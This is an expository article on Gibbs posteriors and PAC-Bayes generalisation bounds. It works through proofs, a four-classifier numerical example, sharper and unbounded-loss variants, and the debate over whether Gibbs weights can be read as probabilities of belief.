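# Gibbs Posteriors and PAC-Bayes Bounds as Measures of Uncertainty in Learned Models

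## Risk, priors and Gibbs posteriors: the terms and the question

A Gibbs posterior is a probability distribution over candidate models, formed by taking weights chosen before looking at the data and shifting them toward the models that fit the data well. PAC-Bayes theory (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") is the part of statistical learning theory that gives upper limits on the average error such models will make on new data. The Gibbs posterior is the distribution that minimises one of the standard limits.

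A theorem about average error does not justify reading a model's weight as a probability that the model is the best one, or that its next answer is right, even though a spread of weight over models looks like a statement of uncertainty. If a model has 68% of the weight, for example, the theorem does not imply a 68% chance of either. Supporting those readings would require a very different kind of evidence.

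### Loss, risk and the data

A model takes an input, such as a photograph, and outputs an answer. We write θ for one of the candidate models. For a neural network, θ is the full list of weights, but if there are only four candidates, it can just be a label. A loss is a number that scores one prediction. For yes-or-no questions, the usual choice is the 0-1 loss, which is 1 for an error and 0 otherwise.

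The risk R(θ) is the expected loss of model θ on new data from the same source. Under the 0-1 loss it is simply the long-run error rate. Nobody observes it, because nobody knows the distribution that produces the data. What anyone can compute is the empirical risk r(θ), the average loss on the n examples in hand:

r(θ) = [ℓ₁(θ) + … + ℓₙ(θ)] / n

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the loss on example i. Inferring R from r requires an assumption about where the examples came from, and the standard one is that they are i.i.d., meaning independent draws from one fixed distribution. Repeated scans of the same patient are not independent, and a change of hospital halfway through data collection changes the distribution.

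With i.i.d. data, the empirical risk of a model that someone picked in advance is right on average and seldom far off. Alquier (2021), in *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds*, works out how seldom. If the loss lies between 0 and 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ,

R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + √( log(1/δ) / 2n )

The symbol δ (ε in Alquier) is the allowed probability that the limit fails because the sample is unrepresentative. A classifier with 20 errors on 200 examples has an empirical risk of 10%, and at δ = 0.05 the formula gives an upper limit of just under 19% on its true error rate.

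A model picked from many candidates because it did well on those same examples probably owes part of its score to luck. For M candidates, Alquier's limit has log(M/δ) in place of log(1/δ), and the extra log M accounts for the search. A neural network has infinitely many possible settings of its weights, so log M is infinite and the limit is useless. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid this by using a penalty that grows with how far the learner moved from a starting distribution.

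### Prior, posterior and the distance between them

The starting distribution is the prior, π. The only requirement is that it be fixed without looking at the data that enter the bound. In ordinary Bayesian statistics a prior expresses beliefs, but *A Primer on PAC-Bayesian Learning* (Guedj, 2019) points out that in PAC-Bayes theory it can also be a way to favour models with a desirable property, such as having few non-zero parameters. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) stresses that the guarantee holds whether or not the prior is true. A badly placed prior makes the bound loose but still valid.

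The posterior, ρ, is any distribution over models chosen after seeing the data. It does not have to come from Bayes' rule; for example, it can put all its weight on the best-fitting model.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior. For a finite set of models it is

KL(ρ‖π) = Σ ρ(θ) log( ρ(θ) / π(θ) )

with natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two distributions are the same, and infinite if the posterior puts weight on something to which the prior gave none. With a uniform prior over four models, an even split between two of them costs log 2, about 0.69, and putting everything on one costs log 4, about 1.39.

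### The Gibbs posterior and its one dial

The Gibbs posterior multiplies each model's prior weight by a factor that shrinks exponentially with its empirical risk, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

ρ(θ) ∝ π(θ) exp(−λ r(θ))

λ is the total weight on the average loss. Guedj notes that at λ = 0 the data have no influence, so the posterior is the prior, and that as λ grows without limit, the posterior concentrates on the model that fits best, or on several if they tie.

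Two other parameters express the same setting as λ. The learning rate η = λ/n is the weight per example, so λr(θ) equals η times the summed loss. The temperature is T = 1/η, a term from physics, where an exponential of the same form describes how likely a system is to be in a state of given energy. Some papers instead call λ itself the inverse temperature. The learning rate is convenient because η = 1 gives exactly Bayes' rule when the loss is the negative log-likelihood (minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened). Other values of η give a tempered posterior, which is called "cold" when η is above 1.

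### Four classifiers

Suppose four classifiers, A to D, answer the same 200 yes-or-no questions, and the prior is uniform.

| Classifier | Errors | Empirical risk | Prior weight | Weight at λ = 40 | Weight at λ = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0.10 | 25% | 68% | 98% |
| B | 24 | 0.12 | 25% | 31% | 2% |
| C | 40 | 0.20 | 25% | 1% | 0% |
| D | 100 | 0.50 | 25% | 0% | 0% |

At λ = 40 the learning rate is η = 0.2 and the temperature is 5. Each extra error multiplies a classifier's weight by e^(−0.2), about 0.82, so B, which makes four more errors than A, has 0.45 times A's weight. At λ = 200 the learning rate is 1, each extra error multiplies the weight by 0.37, and B has about a fiftieth of A's weight. Zeros in the table are weights below one in a million.

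A different prior could have changed this. At λ = 40, B would have more posterior weight than A if its prior weight were more than about 2.2 times A's. At λ = 200, its prior weight would have to be more than about 55 times A's.

In the same example, raising λ lowers the average empirical risk but increases the KL divergence from the prior. The uniform prior has an average empirical risk of 23% and a KL divergence of zero. At λ = 40 the average risk falls to 10.7% and the KL divergence rises to 0.71. At λ = 200 the risk is only slightly lower, at 10.04%, but the KL divergence is 1.30, close to its maximum of 1.39.

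A Gibbs posterior is a distribution, whereas Gibbs sampling is an algorithm that draws from a complicated distribution by updating one coordinate at a time, conditional on the rest. Both are named after the physicist Josiah Willard Gibbs. With four classifiers, four exponentials and a division give the exact weights, so no sampling is needed. For large models, the division requires a sum over every possible θ, which is infeasible. Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin (2015), in *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors*, note that the usual recommendation is then Markov chain Monte Carlo, the family of algorithms that includes Gibbs sampling, but that it is often too slow for big datasets. They study variational approximation instead, which looks for the closest member of a simpler family, such as the Gaussians. An experiment on a large model that reports how "the Gibbs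 posterior" behaved may therefore have used an approximation rather than the distribution itself.

### Where the idea came from

The "PAC" in PAC-Bayes goes back to Valiant (1984), who asked in *A Theory of the Learnable* which concepts a machine can learn in a feasible number of steps. Valiant required an efficient algorithm, but a PAC bound now means any limit on risk that holds with high probability. Shawe-Taylor and Williamson (1997), in *A PAC Analysis of a Bayesian Estimator*, brought such guarantees to Bayesian methods, and McAllester (1998), in *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, proved the first PAC-Bayes bounds. The 1999 journal version, under the same title, states the aim of combining a prior that encodes what one expects with guarantees that hold for all i.i.d. data. McAllester also published *PAC-Bayesian Model Averaging* in 1999, and McAllester's 2003 paper showed that for a finite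 set of models the posterior with the best guarantee is a Gibbs distribution. In the 2000s, Olivier Catoni built much of the theory around Gibbs posteriors and proved the first bounds that compare them with the best risk any candidate could achieve. Econometricians used the same formula in 2003 to avoid a direct maximisation in moment estimation. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker (2013), in *A General Framework for Updating Belief Distributions*, derived it as a way to update beliefs about a quantity such as a median without modelling the whole distribution of the data. They thank their reviewers for pointing out the link to PAC-Bayes, and call its motivation "very different" from their own.

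### Three things people call uncertainty

The narrowest question is how often models drawn from the posterior will be wrong on new data. PAC-Bayes bounds address this by bounding a single unknown number, the average of R(θ) over θ drawn from ρ. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes the theory as controlling this posterior-averaged risk. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset, and anyone with enough fresh labelled examples can check it.

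The average describes the procedure of drawing a classifier at random and using its answer, which differs from letting the classifiers vote. At λ = 40, A holds more than half the weight, so a weighted vote always gives A's answer and errs on 10% of the 200 examples, compared with 10.7% for the random draw. McAllester expected averaging the classifiers' predictions to do better than drawing in general, but in 2003 a better guarantee for it was still an open problem.

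A more ambitious question is which θ is best. To answer it, one would like a credible region, a set of models that holds, say, 95% of the posterior, and one would like such regions to contain the best θ for 95% of datasets. Statisticians disagree about whether A's 68% means anything of this sort. Bissiri and colleagues start from a prior that does express beliefs about the best θ. They require that two observations lead to the same posterior whether they are used together or one after the other, and conclude that the Gibbs formula is the valid update of those beliefs.

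In *When Is Generalized Bayes Bayesian?*, McAlinn and Takanashi (2026) keep the formula but reject that reading. They prove that a Gibbs posterior is an ordinary Bayesian posterior if and only if the loss is a negative log-likelihood, up to scale and a term that depends only on the data. Otherwise they call it a decision posterior, meaning a rule for choosing at random among models, and probability theory does not fix its η. The table illustrates part of their argument. Someone who cared only about expected loss would put all the weight on A and get 10% instead of 10.7%. B has 31% of the weight because the formula penalises distance from the prior, and someone has to choose how strong that penalty is.

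The four classifiers are an awkward case for both camps, because the 0-1 loss on yes-or-no questions does correspond to a likelihood. McAlinn and Takanashi's test is to add up exp(−η × loss) over all possible outcomes and check whether the total depends on θ. Here the total is 1 + e^(−η) for every classifier, so the weights pass. They are the Bayesian beliefs of someone who thinks that one of the four classifiers always gives the true answer and that each recorded label is flipped at random with probability 1/(1 + e^η). That probability is 27% at λ = 200 and 45% at λ = 40. But A disagreed with only 10% of the labels, so neither probability is plausible given the data.

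Another problem is that the weights depend only on error counts. Suppose A and B never err on the same question. They disagree on 44 questions, and A is right on 24 of them. Two equally good classifiers would split those 44 at least that unevenly about two times in three. Now suppose instead that all of A's errors are among B's. They disagree on only four questions and A is right on all four, which is better evidence for A. The Gibbs weights are 68% and 31% in both cases. Researchers can directly test how often such weights are calibrated only where they know the true answer, which usually means in a simulation.

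Most users care about the uncertainty of a single prediction, such as whether the answer to a question is yes. Haußmann, Winterhalder and Ubiali (2026), in *Uncertainty in Physics and AI*, separate this "predictive" uncertainty from "inference" uncertainty about parameters because the two need different checks. Predictions are easier to check because one can eventually see whether the outcome fell in the predicted range. They also split predictive uncertainty into uncertainty from not knowing θ, which shrinks with more data, and randomness in the outcome, which would remain even if θ were known exactly.

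The Gibbs weights capture at most the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing θ. If A outputs "yes" and the other three output "no", the weight behind "yes" is 68% at λ = 40 and 98% at λ = 200, with the same data and the same four answers. If all four output "yes", the weight is 100% at any λ, although each was wrong on at least a tenth of the questions and some of those mistakes may coincide. A PAC-Bayes bound does not solve this problem, because a 20% limit on the average risk is compatible with a model that is always right on four-fifths of its inputs and always wrong on the rest, and the bound does not show which kind of input the user has.

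## What is proved: the PAC-Bayes bound and why it leads to the Gibbs posterior

The PAC-Bayes bound with the simplest proof comes from Catoni, and Alquier's tutorial works through it line by line. It applies to i.i.d. data and to losses between 0 and a known maximum C, which is 1 for the 0-1 loss. Choose the prior π, the weight λ and the failure probability δ before looking at the data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the dataset, every posterior ρ satisfies

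E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + λC²/(8n) + ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / λ

where E_ρ[R] is the average risk of models drawn from ρ and E_ρ[r] is their average empirical risk. Everything on the right-hand side is known once the data are in.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the bound holds for every posterior at once. A learner can therefore try a hundred posteriors on the data, keep a favourite, and still apply the bound to it.

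### The proof in five steps

Begin with a single model θ that someone picked in advance. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the average of independent, bounded quantities tends to stray from its expected value. Applied to the n losses of θ, it gives

E_S[ exp( λ(R(θ) − r(θ)) ) ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) )

Here E_S is the average over the datasets S of size n that the source might have produced. The difference R(θ) − r(θ) is how much better the model looks on the sample than it really is, and the exponential is huge when this difference is large. The inequality means that samples with a large difference are rare enough to keep the average below the bound.

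With 200 examples, λ = 80 and the 0-1 loss, Hoeffding's ceiling is e⁴, about 55. The true average is 53 for a model that errs half the time, but only 3.7 for one that errs 10% of the time. The ceiling is nearly exact for the first model and far too high for the second, which leaves room for the sharper bounds below.

The second step averages over the prior. The inequality holds for each θ separately, with the same right-hand side, so it also holds on average over models drawn from π. The third step swaps the two averages, so that the one over models is inside and the one over datasets is outside:

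E_S[ E_π[ exp( λ(R − r) ) ] ] ≤ exp( λ²C²/(8n) )

Fubini's theorem allows the swap because exponentials are positive and π does not depend on the dataset S. A prior tuned on S would change with S, and the argument would fail at this step.

No posterior has appeared so far. It enters in the fourth step through a formula named after Donsker and Varadhan, which holds for any bounded function h of the model:

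log E_π[ exp(h) ] = max over ρ of { E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π) }

To see why, let π_h be the distribution proportional to π exp(h). Writing out the definition of KL divergence gives

KL(ρ‖π_h) = KL(ρ‖π) − E_ρ[h] + log E_π[ exp(h) ]

The left-hand side is never negative, and it is zero only if ρ = π_h. So E_ρ[h] − KL(ρ‖π) is at most the logarithm, and the two are equal when ρ = π_h.

Now set h = λ(R − r). Whatever posterior the learner picks after seeing the data, λE_ρ[R − r] − KL(ρ‖π) is at most the logarithm of an average under the prior, and the third step has already put a ceiling on that average. Substituting gives

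E_S[ exp( max over ρ of { λE_ρ[R − r] − KL(ρ‖π) } − λ²C²/(8n) ) ] ≤ 1

The last step uses Markov's inequality, which implies that a positive quantity whose average is at most 1 exceeds 1/δ with probability at most δ. So, with probability at least 1 − δ, the exponent is at most log(1/δ) for every ρ at once. Rearranging and dividing by λ gives the bound.

Only the first step uses independence and the maximum loss C, so most extensions to unbounded losses or dependent data replace Hoeffding's inequality and keep the rest of the proof.

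As a check, suppose there are M models, the prior is uniform and the posterior puts all its weight on one of them. The KL divergence is then log M, and the best λ is

λ = √( 8n log(M/δ) ) / C

With this value the theorem reproduces the limit for M candidates from the previous section, including its log(M/δ). For the four classifiers and δ = 0.05, λ is about 84 and the limit for A is 20.5%. (The formula in Alquier's tutorial has the logarithm in the denominator, a misprint that would give λ ≈ 19 and a limit of 34%.)

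### Why the Gibbs posterior is the minimiser

For a fixed λ, two terms of the bound, λC²/(8n) and log(1/δ)/λ, are the same for every posterior. A learner who wants the lowest limit has to minimise what remains, E_ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ. The Donsker–Varadhan formula solves this too, with h = −λr. The distribution π_h is then proportional to π exp(−λr), which is the Gibbs posterior. Calling it ρ̂, the identity behind the formula becomes

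E_ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π)/λ = −(1/λ) log E_π[ exp(−λr) ] + KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ

The first term on the right does not depend on ρ, so the Gibbs posterior ρ̂ is the unique minimiser of the limit, and any other posterior ρ raises the limit by exactly KL(ρ‖ρ̂)/λ. For the four classifiers at λ = 40, the increase is about one percentage point if all the weight is on A and more than ten if the weights stay at the uniform prior.

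Alquier and colleagues study a variational approximation, the member of a simpler family of distributions that is closest to the Gibbs posterior. The same identity shows that this member also has the lowest bound in the family. Because the theorem covers every posterior, the approximation's bound is valid too, though somewhat looser than the exact Gibbs posterior's.

The identity also implies that, of all distributions with the same average empirical risk as ρ̂, the Gibbs posterior has the smallest KL divergence from the prior. A Gibbs posterior therefore minimizes any bound that increases with both the average empirical risk and the KL divergence, possibly in the limit of infinite λ, though the best λ differs from bound to bound. Aminian, Bu and colleagues (2022), in *Information-theoretic Characterizations of Generalization Error for the Gibbs Algorithm*, point to one such bound, in which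 the total weight is n times a constant between 0 and 2.

### Certificates for the four classifiers

The table breaks the limit for the Gibbs posterior into its terms, for δ = 0.05 and a λ fixed in advance. All figures are percentages, and the last row is slightly off because of rounding.

| λ | Average empirical risk | KL divergence / λ | λ/(8n) | log(1/δ)/λ | Limit on average risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
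| 40 | 10.7 | 1.8 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 80 | 10.3 | 1.2 | 5.0 | 3.7 | 20.2 |
| 200 | 10.0 | 0.6 | 12.5 | 1.5 | 24.7 |

The limits are about twice the measured error rate. Most of the excess comes from the last two terms, which are present for any posterior and shrink only with more data. The weight on A rises from 68% to 83% to 98% down the table, while the limit falls and then rises. The posterior looks most certain at λ = 200, where the limit is highest.

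The theorem requires λ to be chosen in advance, so it does not justify picking the lowest of the three limits in the table, 20.2%, after seeing them. That limit may be lowest partly by luck. We can correct for this by splitting δ equally among the three limits. If each fails with probability at most δ/3, all three hold together with probability at least 1 − δ. This replaces log(1/δ) with log(3/δ), and the limits become 25.2%, 21.6% and 25.2%. We can then report the lowest, at λ = 80, which is 1.4 points higher than before the correction.

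The same method works for longer lists. Trying every whole number from 1 to n replaces log(1/δ) with log(n/δ). A geometric grid, in which each value is a fixed multiple of the one before, has only about log n members up to n, so it adds a term of order log log n to log(1/δ) instead. *PAC-Bayesian Inductive and Transductive Learning* (Catoni, 2006) uses an infinite geometric grid and gives each further value a smaller share of δ.

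### Sharper bounds and the faster rate

Catoni also removes the slack in the first step of the proof. The losses are all 0 or 1, so Catoni uses the exact average of the exponential in place of Hoeffding's ceiling and obtains

E_ρ[R] ≤ [ 1 − exp( −( λE_ρ[r] + KL(ρ‖π) + log(1/δ) ) / n ) ] / [ 1 − exp(−λ/n) ]

For a fixed λ, this bound increases with the same combination of fit and KL divergence as before, so the Gibbs posterior with that λ again minimises it. Catoni gives the example of a single classifier with a 20% error rate on 1,000 examples, at δ = 0.01. The bound limits its true error rate to 24.0%, whereas Hoeffding's inequality gives 24.8%.

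A different bound avoids λ altogether. Seeger and Langford proved a first version, and Maurer tightened it. It measures the gap between two error rates with the KL divergence between two biased coins,

kl(q|p) = q log(q/p) + (1 − q) log( (1 − q)/(1 − p) )

With probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

kl( E_ρ[r] | E_ρ[R] ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n

The certificate is the largest value of E_ρ[R] that satisfies this inequality, which a computer finds by numerical search. Since the inequality does not contain λ, a learner can choose λ after seeing the data without splitting δ. In exchange, the bound is looser because of the 2√n inside the logarithm.

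In the next table, all the limits allow a free choice among the three values of λ after the fact.

| λ | Simple bound, δ split | Catoni's sharper bound, δ split | Seeger–Maurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 25.2% | 24.5% | 20.7% |
| 80 | 21.6% | 19.5% | 20.4% |
| 200 | 25.2% | 18.9% | 20.3% |

The three bounds use the same data and the same posteriors, but they are smallest at different values of λ. The simple bound is smallest at λ = 80, a learning rate of 0.4. The sharper one is smallest at λ = 200, a learning rate of 1, and the Seeger–Maurer bound is nearly the same at both values. If a learner sets λ by minimising a bound, the choice therefore depends partly on the slack in that bound. Alquier warns that if the bound is loose, the λ that minimises it will probably not work well in practice.

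The largest gain comes when the posterior contains only models with no training errors. Then kl(0|p) = −log(1 − p), and the Seeger–Maurer bound becomes

E_ρ[R] ≤ 1 − exp( −( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n ) ≤ ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2√n/δ) ) / n

The excess now shrinks roughly like 1/n instead of 1/√n. Suppose A had all the weight and had made no errors on the 200 questions. The simple bound with its best λ would be 10.5%, Seeger–Maurer 3.8%, and Catoni's version, which in this case has log(1/δ) in place of log(2√n/δ), 2.2%. With no errors on 800 questions, the three bounds would be 5.2%, 1.0% and 0.5%.

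This matters for neural networks, which often fit their training data perfectly, but the fast rate helps little if the KL divergence is large. Alquier describes a small image classifier with about a million weights, each −1 or +1, and 10,000 training images. Under a uniform prior, a posterior concentrated on a single network has a KL divergence of roughly 693,000. Dividing by the 10,000 images gives about 69, so the limit on the error rate is effectively 100%, even with no training errors.

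### Computable bounds and oracle inequalities

All the limits so far are certificates: put in the data and a number comes out. A certificate of 20.2% does not show whether a better learning method could have done much better with the same four classifiers. An oracle inequality addresses that question by comparing the Gibbs posterior with the best that anyone could have done with full knowledge of the risks. Alquier derives one by applying Catoni's bound in both directions, so that the empirical risk is neither far below the true risk nor far above it. With probability at least 1 − δ,

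E_ρ̂[R] ≤ min over ρ of { E_ρ[R] + λC²/(4n) + 2( KL(ρ‖π) + log(2/δ) ) / λ }

The right-hand side contains the unknown R, so we can't compute it for a real problem, but we can compute a bound on how far the Gibbs posterior's average risk exceeds that of the best model. For four models with a uniform prior, 200 examples, δ = 0.05 and the best λ (about 90), the gap is at most 22.5 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee. On average over datasets, with a λ of about 47, it is at most 5.9 points. Both bounds halve when the data quadruple, so the Gibbs posterior's average risk approaches that of the best model, even if that model is bad.

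Alquier explains that the gap cannot shrink faster than 1/√n in the worst case, but that it quite often does. The usual condition for this, named after Bernstein, is that a nearly optimal model's loss seldom differs from the best model's, so that the variance of the difference is at most a constant times the excess risk. The gap can then shrink like 1/n, and λ can grow in proportion to n. In this setting Alquier and colleagues give only an oracle inequality, because the corresponding certificate would depend on the unknown best model.

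Aminian and colleagues replace the inequality with an equality. Averaged over datasets and over draws from the Gibbs posterior, the difference between risk and empirical risk equals the symmetrised KL information between the dataset and the drawn model, divided by λ. This information measures how strongly the drawn model depends on the dataset. Because it is never negative, the training error of a Gibbs posterior is, on average, no higher than its risk. The result requires only that the loss be non-negative, and the data need not be i.i.d. But computing the information requires knowing the distribution that produces the data, so the result can't be used to certify a model's risk.

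### What the certificate guarantees

The limit at λ = 80 is 20.2%. Before the data are collected, there is at least a 95% probability that they will produce a correct limit, meaning that the average risk of models drawn from the posterior is below it. The 95% describes the procedure over repeated datasets. Once the 200 questions have been collected, the average risk is either below 20.2% or not, and the theorem does not give a probability for that.

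The certificate also does not turn A's 83% weight into a probability. If A and B both had a true error rate of 11%, the certificate would still be correct, and the 83% would be due to chance in the sample. The proof uses the weights only as the proportions in which to draw models, so the bound would hold just as well for made-up weights.

A variant of the bound comes closer to a statement about one model. Alquier shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ over both the dataset and a single draw θ from the posterior,

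R(θ) ≤ r(θ) + λC²/(8n) + ( log( ρ(θ)/π(θ) ) + log(1/δ) ) / λ

For a Gibbs posterior, the right-hand side is the same whichever model is drawn, because a model with a higher empirical risk has a lower posterior weight and the two effects cancel exactly. Here it is again 20.2%, so a user who draws one classifier and keeps it has the same limit as for the average. But the 95% probability is now over both the data and the random draw of the classifier, and the bound still does not apply to a model that the user chose for some other reason.

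Extending the limit to the combined models takes a further argument. If the loss is convex, as squared error is, the averaged prediction has a risk no higher than the models' average risk, so the limit still holds. The 0-1 loss is not convex, but a weighted majority vote is wrong only on questions where models with at least half the weight are wrong, so its risk is at most twice the average risk. For the four classifiers, this guarantees only that the risk is at most 40.5%, although the vote does slightly better than the random draw on the 200 questions.

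### When the best posterior is Bayes' posterior

The argument so far does not use a likelihood. In *PAC-Bayesian Theory Meets Bayesian Inference*, Germain, Bach and colleagues (2016) take the negative log-likelihood as the loss and set λ = n. The Gibbs posterior is then Bayes' posterior, so Bayes' posterior minimises the bound.

The normalising constant also acquires a meaning. Since exp(−n·r(θ)) is the likelihood of θ, its prior average E_π[exp(−n·r)] is the marginal likelihood, Z, which is the probability that the whole family of models, weighted by the prior, gave to the data. Bayesians use it to choose between families. By the identity from the proof of optimality, the Gibbs posterior satisfies

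n·E_ρ̂[r] + KL(ρ̂‖π) = −log Z

So the fit and the penalty for moving away from the prior combine into one number, and the family with the highest marginal likelihood also has the lowest PAC-Bayes limit. Bayesians have long argued that the marginal likelihood builds in a preference for simple explanations, a form of Occam's razor. Germain and colleagues offer a reason for that preference that does not depend on the prior or the likelihood being true, only on i.i.d. data and a log-loss within a known range [a, b]. To enforce that range they give zero prior weight to any model that breaks it. The limit on the average log-loss is

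a + (b − a)/(1 − e^(a−b)) · [ 1 − e^a (Zδ)^(1/n) ]

The four classifiers fit this scheme because at η = 1 the 0-1 loss corresponds to labels that flip with probability 27%. The log-loss is then 0.313 for a right answer and 1.313 for a wrong one. The formula gives a limit of 0.495. This is 0.313 plus the 18.1% that Catoni's sharper bound gives at λ = 200 when λ is fixed in advance.

The correspondence is exact, but the bound is poor for large datasets. At λ = n, the term λC²/(8n) in the simple bound equals C²/8 for any n, which is 12.5% for the 0-1 loss. Germain and colleagues, who use a cruder constant, give this term as half the squared range of the loss. The sharper bound has a milder version of the same defect. With an average empirical risk of 10%, it tends to 15% as n grows. Germain and colleagues point out that λ = √n makes the constant term vanish as n grows, but then η = 1/√n and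 the posterior is no longer Bayes' posterior. *Improved PAC-Bayesian Bounds for Linear Regression* (2019) also notes the lack of convergence, and adds that the correspondence holds only if the Bayesian's parameters are reinterpreted as predictors. In Bayesian statistics θ is usually an unknown fact about the world, but here it is only a rule for making predictions.

Whether the marginal likelihood and a PAC-Bayes bound agree on the best family also depends on the bound. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) compares the log marginal likelihood with McAllester's 1999 bound and finds that they differ only in the form of the complexity penalty. Per example, the penalty is KL/n for the marginal likelihood and roughly √(KL/2n) for McAllester's bound. When the KL divergence is 1% of n, the first is 0.01 and the second is about 0.07. McAllester's bound therefore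 favours simpler families, and the two criteria can select different ones.

### The same formula as an update of belief

Bissiri and colleagues, who read the prior and posterior as beliefs about the best θ, reach the Gibbs posterior without bounding anything. They treat the choice of a new belief distribution ν as a decision and score each candidate by the sum of two penalties, one for fitting the data badly and one for straying from the prior. Standard decision theory makes the first penalty the expected loss under ν. For the second, they prove that their consistency requirement (two observations must count the same together or in turn) leaves only the KL divergence. The best ν then minimises

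E_ν[summed loss] + KL(ν‖π)

which is the same minimisation as before, with η = 1 for whatever loss they started with.

Bissiri and colleagues' argument rests on quite different assumptions from the PAC-Bayes proof. The data need not be i.i.d., or even random. One example is an expert's statement that θ is close to zero, which enters as a loss that grows with θ². But the argument assumes that a rational update exists and depends only on the prior and the loss, and it gives no guarantee about error rates on new data. Bissiri and colleagues state explicitly that minimising an upper bound on risk would not by itself justify treating the result as beliefs.

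The derivation also leaves η open. Doubling the loss does not change which θ is best, and the doubled loss passes the consistency requirement as easily as the original, but the posterior is different. Only a likelihood comes with a natural scale. Bissiri and colleagues offer five ways to set the weight and do not recommend one over the others:

- choose it subjectively, as a temperature;
- match the expected size of the two penalties before seeing any data;
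- treat it as unknown and give it a prior of its own;
- tune it so that credible regions agree with classical confidence intervals;
- express the prior as a number of imaginary observations and weight the real ones accordingly.

The second method works well in their test case, squared error with a Gaussian prior, where it recovers the weight that a Gaussian likelihood would have implied. With a uniform prior, such as the one for the four classifiers, it gives a weight of zero, and they advise against using it in that case.

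Their own application shows how much the choice of weight can matter. They grouped sixteen southern US states by their Republican vote share in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968, and set the weight by comparison with a classical significance test. Moving the test's threshold from 0.99 to 0.999 changed the weight from 0.0036 to 0.0012, which they describe as "quite stable". But under a flat prior, tripling the weight cubes the odds between any two groupings, so odds of 10 to 1 become 1,000 to 1. That is a large difference for a reader deciding how sure to be about a grouping.

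The two derivations also place conflicting requirements on η as data accumulate. With 200 examples, the λ that minimises the simple bound for one of the four classifiers is about 84, so η is 0.42. With 800 examples it is about 167, and η is 0.21. Following the bound therefore means giving the first 200 examples less weight once the other 600 arrive. The consistency requirement rules this out, because someone who updated in two stages would end up with different beliefs from someone who saw all 800 at once. The conflict eases under Bernstein's condition, where λ can grow in proportion to n and η can stay constant. Even then, the theory only requires η to be small enough, and how small depends on a constant that the user does not know. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory* assumes a condition of this kind for its own 1/n rates.

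## What is proved when losses are unbounded or the prior is poor

The 20.2% limit for the four classifiers relied on two easy conditions. The 0-1 loss cannot exceed 1, and the uniform prior gave the best classifier a quarter of the weight. Many applications meet neither condition. Squared error is unbounded when the outcome is unbounded, and log-loss is infinite when a model gives probability zero to an outcome that occurs. A neural network has so many possible weight settings that the prior probability of any one of them may be below e^(−1000).

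### Why some assumption about large losses is unavoidable

The PAC-Bayes proof needs a maximum loss only where it uses Hoeffding's inequality, so work on unbounded losses replaces that step and keeps the rest. Every replacement requires knowledge, beyond the training data, of how large the losses get.

Suppose a model's loss is 0 except in one case in a million, when it is 1,000,000. Its risk is 1, but a sample of 10,000 examples has a 99% chance of containing no such case, and then the empirical risk is 0. Any method that certified a risk below 1 from 10,000 zeros would be wrong about this model 99% of the time. A useful certificate therefore has to exclude such models by assumption.

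The mildest departure from a bounded loss is a sub-Gaussian one. For some constant v and every t, such a loss satisfies

E[ exp( t(ℓ − R) ) ] ≤ exp( vt² )

The term λC²/(8n) in the simple bound then becomes λv/n. (Alquier's theorem mistakenly squares the constant here.) A bounded loss has v = C²/8, and a normally distributed loss with variance σ² has v = σ²/2 even though it is unbounded.

This condition excludes some common losses. If the noise in a regression is normal, the squared error is the square of a normal variable, and its upper tail shrinks too slowly to be sub-Gaussian. The same v must also work for every model the prior gives weight to, and a linear predictor with unlimited coefficients can make arbitrarily large errors. Papers on squared error often solve the second problem by capping the predictions. Log-loss on a finite set of outcomes can be bounded even more simply, by mixing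 a little uniform probability into each prediction. With 1% spread over two outcomes, no probability falls below 0.5% and the loss never exceeds 5.3. The certificate then applies only to the mixed model.

Rodríguez-Gálvez, Thobaben and Skoglund (2023), in *More PAC-Bayes bounds*, cover the sub-Gaussian case and many others with one theorem. They assume a known ceiling on the logarithm of the exponential average, and they let the user pick the best λ after seeing the data. For a sub-Gaussian loss with v = σ²/2, their gap between risk and empirical risk is

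√( 2σ² ( KL(ρ‖π) + log(en/δ) ) / n )

The method sorts the possible outcomes by KL divergence into n bins of width 1, fixes a good λ for each bin in advance, and gives each bin a share δ/n of the failure probability. The bin width adds 1 and the split adds log n, which turns log(1/δ) into log(en/δ). The theorem does not cover KL divergences above n, where the bound would be useless anyway. For n = 10,000 the added terms total about 10, which matters if the KL divergence is 1 but hardly at all if it is 1,000.

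Rodríguez-Gálvez and colleagues report that two papers from 2020 and 2021 mistakenly optimised λ on the data without loosening the bound to account for this, and that one of the two teams later published a correction.

### Finite variance, and what high confidence costs

Suppose all we know is that no model's loss has a variance above κ. Alquier and Guedj proved a bound for this case in 2018. As Alquier states it, with probability at least 1 − δ, every posterior satisfies

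E_ρ[R] ≤ E_ρ[r] + √( κ( 1 + χ²(ρ‖π) ) / (nδ) )

where χ² is the chi-square divergence, another measure of how far the posterior has moved from the prior. The proof is short. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

( E_ρ[R − r] )² ≤ E_π[ (ρ/π)² ] · E_π[ (R − r)² ]

The first factor on the right is 1 + χ² by definition. The second averages at most κ/n over datasets, so by Markov's inequality it exceeds κ/(nδ) with probability at most δ.

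The gap depends on 1/δ rather than log(1/δ), so it grows quickly as δ shrinks. With κ = 1, χ² = 0 and n = 10,000, it is 0.045 at δ = 0.05 and 0.32 at δ = 0.001. Reducing it to 0.045 at δ = 0.001 would take 500,000 examples.

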